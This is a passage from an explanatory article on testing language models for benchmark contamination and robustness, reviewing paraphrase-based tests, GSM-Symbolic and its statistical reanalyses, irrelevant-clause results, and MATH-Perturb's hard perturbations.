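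Rephrasing can also create reworded copies of benchmark items by accident. If a web page contains a test question and its solution, a rephraser will produce a new version of both, much as an evaluator's paraphraser would. Niklaus and colleagues searched for runs of words shared with benchmarks and found matches in 735 documents per billion tokens of rephrased text, compared with 841 in the web text it came from. They take this as a sign that leaked test items did not cause their models' gains. But such searches miss reworded copies, so the count could fall even if every leaked item remained in reworded form.

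Niklaus and colleagues found that format affects scores. Training on the table format raised scores on one reading test by almost 19 points over ordinary web text, but lowered them on a test of everyday reasoning. They also warn that a score can be higher because the data is better or because it resembles the benchmarks.

### A fact stored under one phrasing or five

A small experiment in *User as Engram* (Li, 2026), a paper on personal assistants, shows why it matters which phrasings a model has trained on. Li used an unusual kind of language model that looks up entries in a memory table based on the last few words it has processed. Li can write a new fact, such as the name of a user's doctor, into the entries for one phrasing without changing the rest of the model.

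He stored four facts under one phrasing each, then asked for each fact in five other ways. The model's first choice was correct for 10 of the 20 phrasings:

| Fact | Correct, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The user's doctor | 4 |
| The opening hours of a company | 3 |
| The headquarters of another company | 2 |
| The user's favourite spice | 1 |

Whether a new phrasing recalled a fact depended on whether it ended in the same words as the stored phrasing. "I love the spice" did not recall the spice fact because Li had stored it under "my favorite spice is". When he stored each fact under all five phrasings, recall rose to 100%.

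Recall is linked to shared words because the table works by matching words. An ordinary language model has no such table and can connect phrasings that share few words, as the results of Yang and colleagues suggest. Four facts are also too few to estimate a general rate, so the 50% figure should not be applied to other models.

The perfect score came after all five phrasings were in the table, so they were no longer held out. An evaluator who knew only the score would think the model recalls each fact however the question is worded, when it has a separate stored entry for each wording. It would probably have failed on a sixth phrasing with a different ending. Training an ordinary model on many paraphrases from one generator could cause a milder version of this problem, where the model does well on that generator's usual phrasings and worse on others.

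### Training for consistency across paraphrases

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained models to give the same answer to differently worded versions of a question. He took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, ARC and two other benchmarks, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase every question once. He then tested Llama 3.1 8B on the original and both paraphrases, with the answer options in eight different orders, and kept a question only if the model was right in all eight orders for one or two of the three versions. This left about 10,000 questions on which wording seemed to matter.

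He trained three small models on 70% of these questions and tested them on another 15%. In training, the models learned to restate the question, write their own paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct.

Choi measured consistency with a score he calls XParaCon. For each question, he calculated the model's accuracy on each of the three versions and the standard deviation of these three figures. Then:

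XParaCon = −log₂(average standard deviation)

If the score rises by 1, the average spread has halved. The table below converts his scores back into spreads, in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Model and questions | Accuracy, before and after | Spread, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 22.0 → 16.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 |
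| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Consistency improved in five of the six cases, but in one of those five, Llama in mathematics, accuracy fell by more than 5 points. Llama became more consistent partly by giving wrong answers more consistently. XParaCon gives the same score to consistently wrong answers as to consistently right ones, because a model that chose the wrong option every time would also have a spread of zero.

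Llama's consistency improved by far the most, but this result is also the least reliable, because Choi had selected the questions for Llama's inconsistency on them. Almost any change to the model would have made it look more consistent on those questions, just as a model retested only on questions it got right would get some of them wrong. This problem doesn't affect the other two models, whose spreads changed by at most 2 points. The trained models also received a different test prompt, with an instruction to paraphrase the question first. Without results for untrained models with the same prompt, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training.

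The test questions were new to the models, but Gemini and Claude had written every paraphrase in both the training and test sets. Choi describes the aim as robustness to superficial changes of wording. His results support a narrower claim, that training somewhat improved consistency across the original wording and these two paraphrasers' styles. Neither his study nor any other described here tested models on paraphrases from an unseen generator, so the generator effect defined earlier remains unmeasured.

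The choice of generator seems to affect scores even before any training. On the full set of mathematics questions, untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.7% on the originals, 58.2% on Claude's paraphrases and 53.8% on Gemini's. Gemini may have changed the correct answer more often, or its style may have been harder for Llama. With Choi's two paraphrasers, a researcher could easily run a cross-generator test by training on Gemini's paraphrases alone and testing on Claude's.

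### What hiding the paraphrases protects against

If an evaluator keeps a paraphrase set secret, a developer cannot train on those exact texts, or test many versions of a model on them and release the one that happens to score best. Secrecy also stops the paraphrases from spreading online and ending up in later training data by accident.

But the paraphraser is often a model that anyone can use, and the original questions are public. Suppose an evaluator uses GPT-4.1-mini to reword GSM8K and keeps the results private. A developer who wants a robust model also uses GPT-4.1-mini to reword GSM8K, then trains on the output with the original answers. The developer has never seen the hidden set but has trained on other samples from the same source. This is in effect a random split of one collection of paraphrases into a training set and a test set, a practice that Finegan-Dollak and colleagues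 criticised in work on database queries.

Some of the hidden paraphrases may even appear in the training set word for word. When Cegin and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 195 paraphrases of each banking sentence, about 10% of the outputs were exact duplicates, despite settings that encouraged variety. Long mathematics problems would produce fewer exact duplicates than short banking sentences, but near-duplicates would be enough to weaken the test.

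A high score on such a hidden set shows that the model can handle new samples of one generator's wording, but not that it can handle wording from people or from a very different generator. If the model memorised the original questions with their answers, hiding the paraphrases does not stop it from recognising those questions in new words.

Using the same generator can help an evaluator find out whether a developer trained on a published paraphrase set. Suppose a model scores 90% on public paraphrases and 80% on hidden ones that the same generator wrote from the same questions. The two sets should be about equal in style, difficulty and rate of faulty items, so the 10-point gap suggests that the model was trained on the public paraphrases themselves. The gap would be much harder to interpret if different generators had written the two sets.

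To test robustness to wording in general, a hidden set needs paraphrases from several sources, preferably including people, with a separate score for each source. People do not always write varied paraphrases, as the banking study shows, but their wording does not come from a model that a developer can run. Keeping secret which models wrote the paraphrases would help less, because only a few models are popular and, if Wang and colleagues are right, their outputs tend to take similar forms.

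### Distance and validity

Evaluators want paraphrases that are far from the training text but have exactly the same meaning as the original, and these aims often conflict. A paraphrase that swaps two synonyms is easy to verify but hardly tests anything. One that changes the order of events, the sentence structure and most of the words is a better test, but it is easier to get wrong and harder to check.

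Wang and colleagues found that choosing the least predictable of several paraphrases in each round made the wording more varied but lost more of the meaning. Models that settled into tighter cycles tended to preserve the meaning better. Raising the randomness of the output added some variety at first and then produced nonsense.

Filters can make a set of paraphrases less varied even if they work well. The invented figures below describe 1,000 candidate paraphrases, half close to the original wording and half distant. The filter catches 80% of the faulty paraphrases in both groups, but it rejects more of the valid distant ones than the valid close ones, because it is less obvious that they mean the same as the original.

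| | Close | Distant |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 500 | 500 |
| Faulty candidates | 10 | 60 |
| Valid paraphrases kept | 480 | 300 |
| Faulty paraphrases kept | 2 | 12 |
| Faulty share of those kept | 0.4% | 3.8% |

Distant paraphrases make up half of the candidates but only 39% of the final set, and still contain most of its errors. If the model does worse on the distant group, the evaluator has to rule out those errors before attributing the lower score to the wording. A stricter filter would remove more of the errors, but it would also leave even fewer distant paraphrases.

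Faghih and colleagues limit word overlap in their paraphrases but still describe them as a conservative lower bound on how much real wording varies, which seems right. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) warns that automatic scores that compare a paraphrase with a few approved examples can also discourage diversity and penalise correct alternatives.

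The conflict between varying the wording and preserving the meaning is more severe for some questions and models than for others. Cegin and colleagues checked all of ChatGPT's banking paraphrases by hand and judged them all valid, although they were more varied than the workers' versions. With the same instructions, the open model Falcon-40B produced many paraphrases that missed the point, and the researchers had to discard about a quarter. But a question about a bank's opening hours can keep its meaning after a loose rewording, whereas a single misplaced "each" or "more than" in a mathematics problem changes the answer.

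## Do new names and numbers make a stricter test?

An evaluator can avoid much of this conflict by changing an item so that it has a different answer, then computing that answer. Symbolic variants do this by putting new names and numbers into a template made from an old item. Nobody then has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing, and a model that has memorised the old answer gets no credit for it.

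### Building a template

The problem about Ana's pens shows the steps:

1. Mark the names, objects and numbers as variables: "[name] buys *b* boxes of *p* [objects] and gives away *g*. How many are left?"
2. Write the solution in the same variables: *b* × *p* − *g*.
3. Give each variable a range, such as 2 to 12 for *b* and *p* and 1 to 20 for *g*.
4. Add conditions that keep the problem sensible. Here, *g* must not be larger than *b* × *p*.
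5. Sample values, discard any that break a condition, and compute the answer.

The values 7, 8 and 9 give the variant from the earlier example, whose answer is 47. The values 2, 3 and 9 don't meet the condition, because nobody can give away 9 pens out of 6. More than 2,000 combinations do meet it. Problems that involve division need a further condition. In the museum problem, the money left after the adults have paid must be a multiple of the child's price, or the number of children won't be a whole number.

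As before, the meaning matcher fails on the new numbers, but the procedure replayer handles them. If the evaluator changes only the names and objects, the answer is still 19, so the variant tests little more than a paraphrase does.

### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this method to GSM8K. They turned 100 of its test questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, from small open ones with 2 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Before each question, the model received eight worked examples and an instruction to think step by step.

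Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on questions with new names and numbers than on the 100 original questions. The median fall was 5.9 percentage points, although GPT-4o lost only 0.1. Accuracy also differed between the 50 tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Scores stayed close to those on the originals when only the names changed, fell more when only the numbers changed, and fell most when both changed. The models would show this pattern if they had memorised answers to the original questions, but also if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

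The researchers also made the problems longer. In one template, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. An extra clause lowers the rate to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the call costs $24. A second extra clause then takes 25% off any bill above $10, which reduces the total to $18. The original method gives the wrong answer to both longer versions, so solving them requires more than solving a symbolic variant does. A separate version adds a clause that looks relevant but has no effect on the answer.

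The table shows accuracy, in percent, for four of the models.

| Model | Originals | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation for the lower scores on new numbers. Their main conclusion is a broader hypothesis that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data. That description fits Phi-3-mini better than o1-preview, whose accuracy hardly changed as the problems grew longer.

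### How much of the fall was chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed the published scores in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Their main objection is that a score on 100 questions is imprecise. Phi-3.5-mini answered 88 of the original questions correctly, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80% to 93%. Its average on the variants, 82.1%, falls within that range. Ivanova and colleagues tested each of the 25 models separately and found a significant fall for only three (Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct and Phi-2) and a significant rise for one (Llama 3 8B).

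They also argue that chance explains the differences between the 50 tests. If a model answers each of *N* questions correctly with probability *p*, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of:

√(*N* × *p* × (1 − *p*))

For Phi-3.5-mini, with *N* = 100 and *p* = 0.82, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 3.8 questions. The observed figure was 3.4, slightly lower than this simple model predicts. The formula gives its highest value at *p* = 0.5, so accuracy that falls from 90% towards 50% will vary more from test to test, whatever the reason for the fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the growing variation on longer problems as a sign that models were struggling to match patterns.

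Some of the published scores may also be wrong. For five pairs of models, the basic version and the version trained to follow instructions have the same score and standard deviation on the variants. Two different models are very unlikely to match so closely, and the most likely reason is a copying error. Two of the four significant results come from these pairs: Gemma 7B's fall of 24.4 points and Llama 3 8B's rise of 13.6. When other researchers later reran both models, Gemma 7B scored almost the same on the variants as on the originals, and Llama 3 8B scored lower.

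In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that they disagree with Ivanova and colleagues about what reasoning is. They argue that a system that has understood a grade-school problem should solve it every time, so its results should not vary like coin tosses. If it solves the original, it should solve any version with different names. The models did not meet that standard, and Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed a renamed version of a problem it had solved. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

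The two sides are partly answering different questions. Inconsistent answers to renamed problems show that a model is not a perfect reasoner. Whether it has memorised the originals is a more specific question. If it has, it should score higher on them than on equally difficult new problems. The original significance test cannot settle this second question because it treated the score on the 100 originals as exact, ignoring the luck in that score. Ivanova and colleagues' approach suits the question better, and even they found some evidence of a general fall. They compared scores across a group of seven models from different families. The difference was just significant when they chose the largest model in each family (p = 0.047) and just short of significance when they chose the smallest (p = 0.078).

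### Running the test again

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models, which gave them results for every question rather than only averages. Results for each question matter because the 5,000 variants are not independent evidence. A model may solve all 50 versions of a template that is easy for it, or fail all 50 if it misinterprets the template.

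Their statistical method, a mixed-effects model, gives each template its own baseline difficulty. It then estimates how much the odds of a correct answer change, on top of that baseline, when the model gets a variant instead of the original. In symbols, if *p* is the probability of a correct answer:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = baseline of the template + *v*

Here *v* applies only to variants and is zero for originals. Długosz and colleagues report it as an odds ratio, exp(*v*), which is 1 if variants are as hard as originals. An odds ratio of 0.5 means variants have half the odds of a correct answer. A template the model solves 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, so the odds on its variants would be 2 to 1, or 67%. A template it solves 99% of the time would drop only to 98%. To measure each estimate's precision, they repeated the calculation 2,000 times on random selections of templates.

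Eight of the 20 models scored significantly lower on the variants than on the originals, and none scored significantly higher. With 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one significant difference. After a correction for the number of tests, only Phi-2's drop was still significant, from 60.0% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants.

This weakens claims about individual models, but the other 12 may still have had difficulty with the variants. In the new results, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, by a median of about 6 points, much as in the original study. A fall of that size is hard to confirm for any one model with only 100 original questions. The 19 results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions were easier than the variants for some reason unrelated to memory, nearly every model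 would have scored lower on the variants.

### The effect of larger numbers

The variants did have one such disadvantage, because they contained larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues published one template as an example. In the original question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls, which works out to 14. In the template, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original question.

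Ivanova and colleagues estimated how changing the numbers affects a model that sets up the problem perfectly but sometimes adds or subtracts incorrectly. They measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, then calculated the chance of getting all three steps of the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers. That 4.5-point drop is close to the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was less than 1 point. The calculation covers only one template, which may not be typical.

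Długosz and colleagues measured the shift across all 100 templates. They extracted every whole number written in digits from the questions and compared the originals with the variants using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic. This is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = the largest value of |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

*F*₁(*x*) and *F*₂(*x*) are the shares of numbers in each set that are no larger than *x*. The result was *D* = 0.12. For example, if 70% of the numbers in the originals were no larger than some value, only 58% of those in the variants might be.

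Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this problem and concluded that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, but they were looking at the answers and intermediate results, not the numbers in the questions. They also extracted the calculations from Gemma 2 9B's responses and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a problem takes four calculations and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting them all right is about 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. The extra arithmetic mistakes would then account for a little over 2 of the 7.9 points that the model lost in the original study.

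To separate the two effects, Długosz and colleagues scored each question on the size of its numbers by summing their base-10 logarithms. The original problem about Ana's pens, with 4, 6 and 5, scores 2.1, and the variant with 7, 8 and 9 scores 2.7. They then added this score to the mixed-effects model. The table shows the eight models for which the variants had been significantly harder.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after allowing for number size | Still significant? |
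|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

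Four of the eight results lost statistical significance when number size was allowed for. In those four models, the estimated disadvantage of the variants shrank by about a fifth to a half on the log scale, but all four odds ratios were still well below 1. Larger numbers therefore explain part of the fall in some models, but the data are too limited to show whether anything else explains the rest.

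Other studies have tried to distinguish mistakes in calculation from mistakes in reasoning. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*, also generated new numbers from templates and automatically sorted the errors into these two kinds. They conclude that language models are weak against numerical variation and may not be fully capable of valid reasoning. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) created GSM-Ranges, a version of GSM8K with much larger numbers. According to Długosz and colleagues, its results show that a calculator may not be enough to solve the problem, because large numbers often disrupt a model's reasoning as well as its arithmetic. If so, a model can set up a problem correctly with small numbers and incorrectly with large ones, without having memorised either version.

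### Did any models rely on learned patterns?

Długosz and colleagues looked for other causes by changing the eight worked examples before each question. One version reworded the solutions and another divided them into "Given", "To find" and "Solution". Two more replaced the solutions with short Python programs, so the model only had to write a program and a computer did the arithmetic.

These changes affected the eight models differently. Phi-2 still did significantly worse on variants in both text formats, but not when it could write a program. With the simpler program format, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants, which suggests that its errors in the text formats came from the arithmetic and not from misinterpreting the problems. Gemma 2B did better on variants once the examples listed the given quantities separately, perhaps because this made it easier to match each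 number to its object. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% when the examples were only reworded, and it often returned no answer.

Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B did significantly worse on variants only when given the standard examples, and the size of the numbers seemed to matter little in that format. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find was that the two models were repeating patterns from their training data. The evidence for this argument by elimination is thin. With reworded examples, Gemma 2 9B still lost 5.5 points on the variants and Mathstral lost 4.3. Those drops were not significant, but they are not much smaller than the significant drops of 7.9 and 6.9 points with the standard examples. Długosz and colleagues present all these explanations as hypotheses, and note that the models may have had more training on some formats than on others.

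All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent, because the aim was to repeat the original study. Even so, individual scores differed from the published ones by up to 27 points, possibly because the models had been updated or the prompts differed slightly. The measure of number size also ignores fractions and decimals. These results are therefore a better guide to how researchers should analyse such tests than to how current models would perform on them.

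### Irrelevant clauses

The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* is that adding an irrelevant clause to a problem lowers models' accuracy. This result also holds up best against the statistical objections, because Ivanova and colleagues found that the drop was significant for every model.

In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, since the smaller kiwis still count, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185. In another, the task is to work out what a shopper should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. Last year's prices don't affect the total, but o1-preview took 10% off it.

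Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models eight solved versions of the same question, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause. Llama 3 8B did no better. The examples contained the procedure it needed, so this result is surprising if the model was good at copying procedures. Some weaker models improved a great deal.

These clauses may be less irrelevant than they appear, because people rarely include a detail in a school problem for no reason. A reader may assume the five small kiwis are supposed to matter. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released the original questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 variants. GPT-5.5 then classified each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant.

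It judged only 117 of the 945 clauses, or 12%, to be truly irrelevant. One approved clause mentions a discount for buying at least 50 items, in a problem about a smaller purchase. One rejected clause said that three of a basketball player's shots had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could easily change the total. Accuracy fell about as sharply on the full set as in the original study, but on the 117 approved questions it fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, and none of these falls was statistically distinguishable from zero.

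This is good evidence that ambiguous clauses caused much of the fall in the new set. It applies to GPT-4o as well as to the newer models, so better models are not the whole explanation. It is harder to tell whether it also applies to Apple's questions, because nobody outside the original team can check them, though the two examples about kiwis and last year's prices seem clear. The audit may also make the approved set look easier than it should, because GPT-5.5 may misread the same clauses as the tested models and reject questions they would have got wrong. A second auditor, Claude Opus, approved 36% of the clauses and often disagreed with GPT-5.5. The falls were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor, so the result depends less on one model's judgement.

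### Tests that change the story as well

*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) makes GSM8K questions more complex through equivalence transformations, which replace part of a problem with something equal to it. For example, "6 pens" could become "half of 12 pens". Models trained for mathematics kept most of their accuracy, while general-purpose models did considerably worse.

Negi and colleagues also gave the questions to people. Their results were similar to those of models with about 7 billion parameters, while models with more than 70 billion were more accurate than the people and less affected by the changes. The people had presumably not memorised GSM8K, so if their accuracy also falls on modified questions, the modifications have made the questions harder, and an equal fall in a model's score can be explained without memorisation.

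*GSM-SEM* (2026) does almost the opposite of a template, generating new versions of a problem that differ in meaning but keep the calculations and the answer. People checked all the published questions. The 14 recent models in the study did consistently worse on these versions than on the originals, and worse still when the researchers combined new stories with new numbers. A model that had stored only the procedure for each template should not do much worse with new numbers, so the larger drop from combining the changes suggests that recognising which procedure applies is part of the difficulty. But a new story can be harder to follow even when the calculations are the same, and the benchmark is designed only to keep the difficulty similar.

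### Interpreting the results

If a model has memorised answers, its mistakes on variants should include the old answers, such as 19 for the problem about Ana's pens. An evaluator can count these and compare them with the number of other plausible wrong answers. A high count would be much better evidence of memorisation than a lower average score, which can also come from harder arithmetic or a confusing problem. A low count would be less conclusive, because a model may recall the old answer, reject it as inconsistent with the new numbers, and then make an unrelated mistake.

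Evaluators can also design variants that rule out some of the other explanations. The simplest precaution is to sample numbers with as many digits as the originals and to check that every template can reproduce its own original. Letting models write programs also helps. In Długosz and colleagues' results, number size had no significant effect in either program format, and no model did significantly worse on the variants in the more structured format. Because each template has only one original, making the original score more precise requires more templates, not more variants.

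GPT-4o answered 95.0% of the originals and 94.9% of the variants correctly. If it had relied on stored answers for 20 of the 100 questions, its accuracy on the variants should have been much lower. Stored answers therefore cannot account for most of its score on the originals, although the test could have missed a fall of a few points. A paraphrase test could not have shown this, because paraphrasing a question leaves its answer unchanged.

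The same evidence is weaker for models released since then. The templates and 5,000 generated questions are public, so developers may have trained on them, deliberately or not. A model that had only memorised answers would still fail on new values from the same templates, but one that had learned procedures from the published versions could succeed. Such training may not help much. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, generated from a separate set of templates, it became slightly better at problems of that kind and worse at those with two extra clauses.

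A model can also learn the necessary procedures without contamination. GSM8K comes with 7,473 solved training problems, and its questions need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Many of its test questions probably use the same sequence of steps as some training problem with a different story. A model that had stored those sequences could do equally well on the originals and on every symbolic variant. To distinguish it from a model that works out the steps for itself, an evaluator has to change the problem so that the familiar sequence gives the wrong answer.

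## Do changes to the method of solution make a stricter test?

A small edit can change the method a problem requires. In the example about Ana's pens, the recipe "boxes times pens per box, minus pens given away" no longer works when the number of boxes is the unknown. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 279 hard perturbations of this kind, written from competition problems, along with 279 simple perturbations that the original method still solves.

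### An original problem and its hard version

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, and 10 of these are runs of three neighbours, so the answer is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, three of the ten people give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sat next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices of presenters. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, but the other two must be that person's neighbours, in either order. That leaves 20 choices, so the probability is 20/720, or 1/36. A simple perturbation could seat twelve people instead of ten, and counting runs of neighbours would still work,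 giving 12/220.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the hard version in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it required only that all three people sit consecutively and answered 1/12. That condition is necessary, but the order also matters.

The boundary between the two kinds of change is partly a matter of judgement. A solver could also reach 1/36 by multiplying the old answer by 1/3, the chance that the person in the middle presents second, so the old method still gives part of the solution.

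### Design and results

The problems come from level 5 of MATH, its hardest level, with 164 from the training set and 115 from the test set. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote one simple and one hard version of each. They kept the edits as small as possible and made sure that both new answers differed from the original. A second annotator checked every answer, and the researchers reviewed every problem where the answer from OpenAI's o1-mini differed from the key.

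Most simple versions have new numbers, but the changes in the hard versions vary more. For example, annotators raised the degree of a polynomial, removed a symmetry that had made the problem easy, or made a number so large that listing every case was no longer practical. The models were not allowed to run code, because a brute-force search would have solved many of the problems.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, for nine of the 18 models.

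| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Fall from original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
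| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 15.4 |

Across all 18 models, the median fall was 1.6 points on the simple versions and 21 points on the hard ones. The simple versions act as a control because both sets have new answers. If the models had mainly memorised answers, their scores should have fallen almost as much on the simple versions as on the hard ones.

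MetaMath 13B showed that pattern. It solved 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 5.2% of those from the test set. On the simple versions it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on training problems disappeared when the numbers changed. The strongest models showed a different pattern. On the hard versions, o1-mini lost 14.6 points on problems from the training set and 17.4 on those from the test set. Its drop was therefore not specific to problems in MATH's official training set, though o1-mini may also have trained on the public test set.

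### Are the changed problems simply harder?

Harder problems would lower the scores of any solver, whether or not it had memorised anything. Huang and colleagues accept that their hard set is more difficult, and their instructions asked for problems that need harder problem-solving skills. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that the changes make the problems somewhat more complex. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that such changes make it hard to separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the change itself.

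In another pair, the original question asks for every integer n such that ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. Treating even and odd n separately gives n = 5. The hard version divides by 9 and 3 instead of 4 and 2, and asks for the smallest solution. A solver now has to consider three possible remainders when n is divided by 3, one of which gives two solutions, 10 and 13. The hard version therefore takes more work even for someone who has never seen the original.

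Huang and colleagues respond by examining the errors on problems where a model failed the hard version but solved the original or the simple one. These problems made up 20% to 48% of the benchmark, depending on the model. Restricting the analysis to these problems excludes those that a model can't solve in any form, but it doesn't remove the difference in difficulty, because a model can solve an easy problem and fail a harder one without having memorised either.

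They then read 20 error cases and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By memorisation they mean that the model answered as if the original conditions still held, or applied the old technique without checking whether it was suitable. At face value, the estimate would explain about half of o1-mini's fall, but with so few cases, memorisation could have caused between about 20% and 60% of its errors.

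### Wrong answers that match the old answer

A solver that finds a problem too hard should make ordinary mistakes, such as slips in algebra, missed cases or unjustified steps. A solver that reuses the solution to the original problem should more often give the original answer, or follow the original steps up to the point where the new condition matters. The original answer is easier to count, so the table shows how often it appeared among wrong answers to the hard versions.

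| Model | Wrong answers | Equal to the old answer | Share of wrong answers | Share of all 279 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 60 | 9 | 15.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 | 10 | 16.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 169 | 14 | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 171 | 13 | 7.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 251 | 18 | 7.2% | 6.5% |

Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to become the next bottleneck as models improve, because it accounts for a larger share of strong models' errors. But the last column shows that strong models gave the old answer to fewer problems than weak models did. Memorisation's share of errors rose only because other errors fell even faster.

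Repeating the original problems' answers explains little of the overall fall in accuracy. If o1-mini had solved all nine of those problems, its accuracy would have risen from 78.5% to 81.7%, still far below its 94.3% on the originals. Some of the matching answers are probably coincidences. A person who had never seen the original problem about the round table could overlook the order of the presenters and answer 1/12. Across all 18 models, 6.5% of wrong answers to hard versions matched the original answer, compared with 4.5% for simple versions.

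The count also misses some cases of reuse. The original problem with rounding asked for all solutions, while the new version asks only for the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts at the new version, o1-mini still gave both 10 and 13. This would not count as a match, because the old answer was 5. Someone has to read the model's working to find such errors.

An evaluator could write new pairs of problems and keep both versions private, then measure how often a model gives the original's answer to the hard version by chance. If this happens often, the wording of the hard version must be causing the mistake, because the model cannot have trained on either problem.

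### Showing the model the original solution

Huang and colleagues also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. They expected this to help where the old method worked and to mislead models where it didn't. Nearly every model improved on the simple versions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising from 58.4% to 83.2%. On the hard versions, the gains were mostly below 5 points. o1-mini's score did not change, because 24 wrong answers became right and 24 right answers became wrong.

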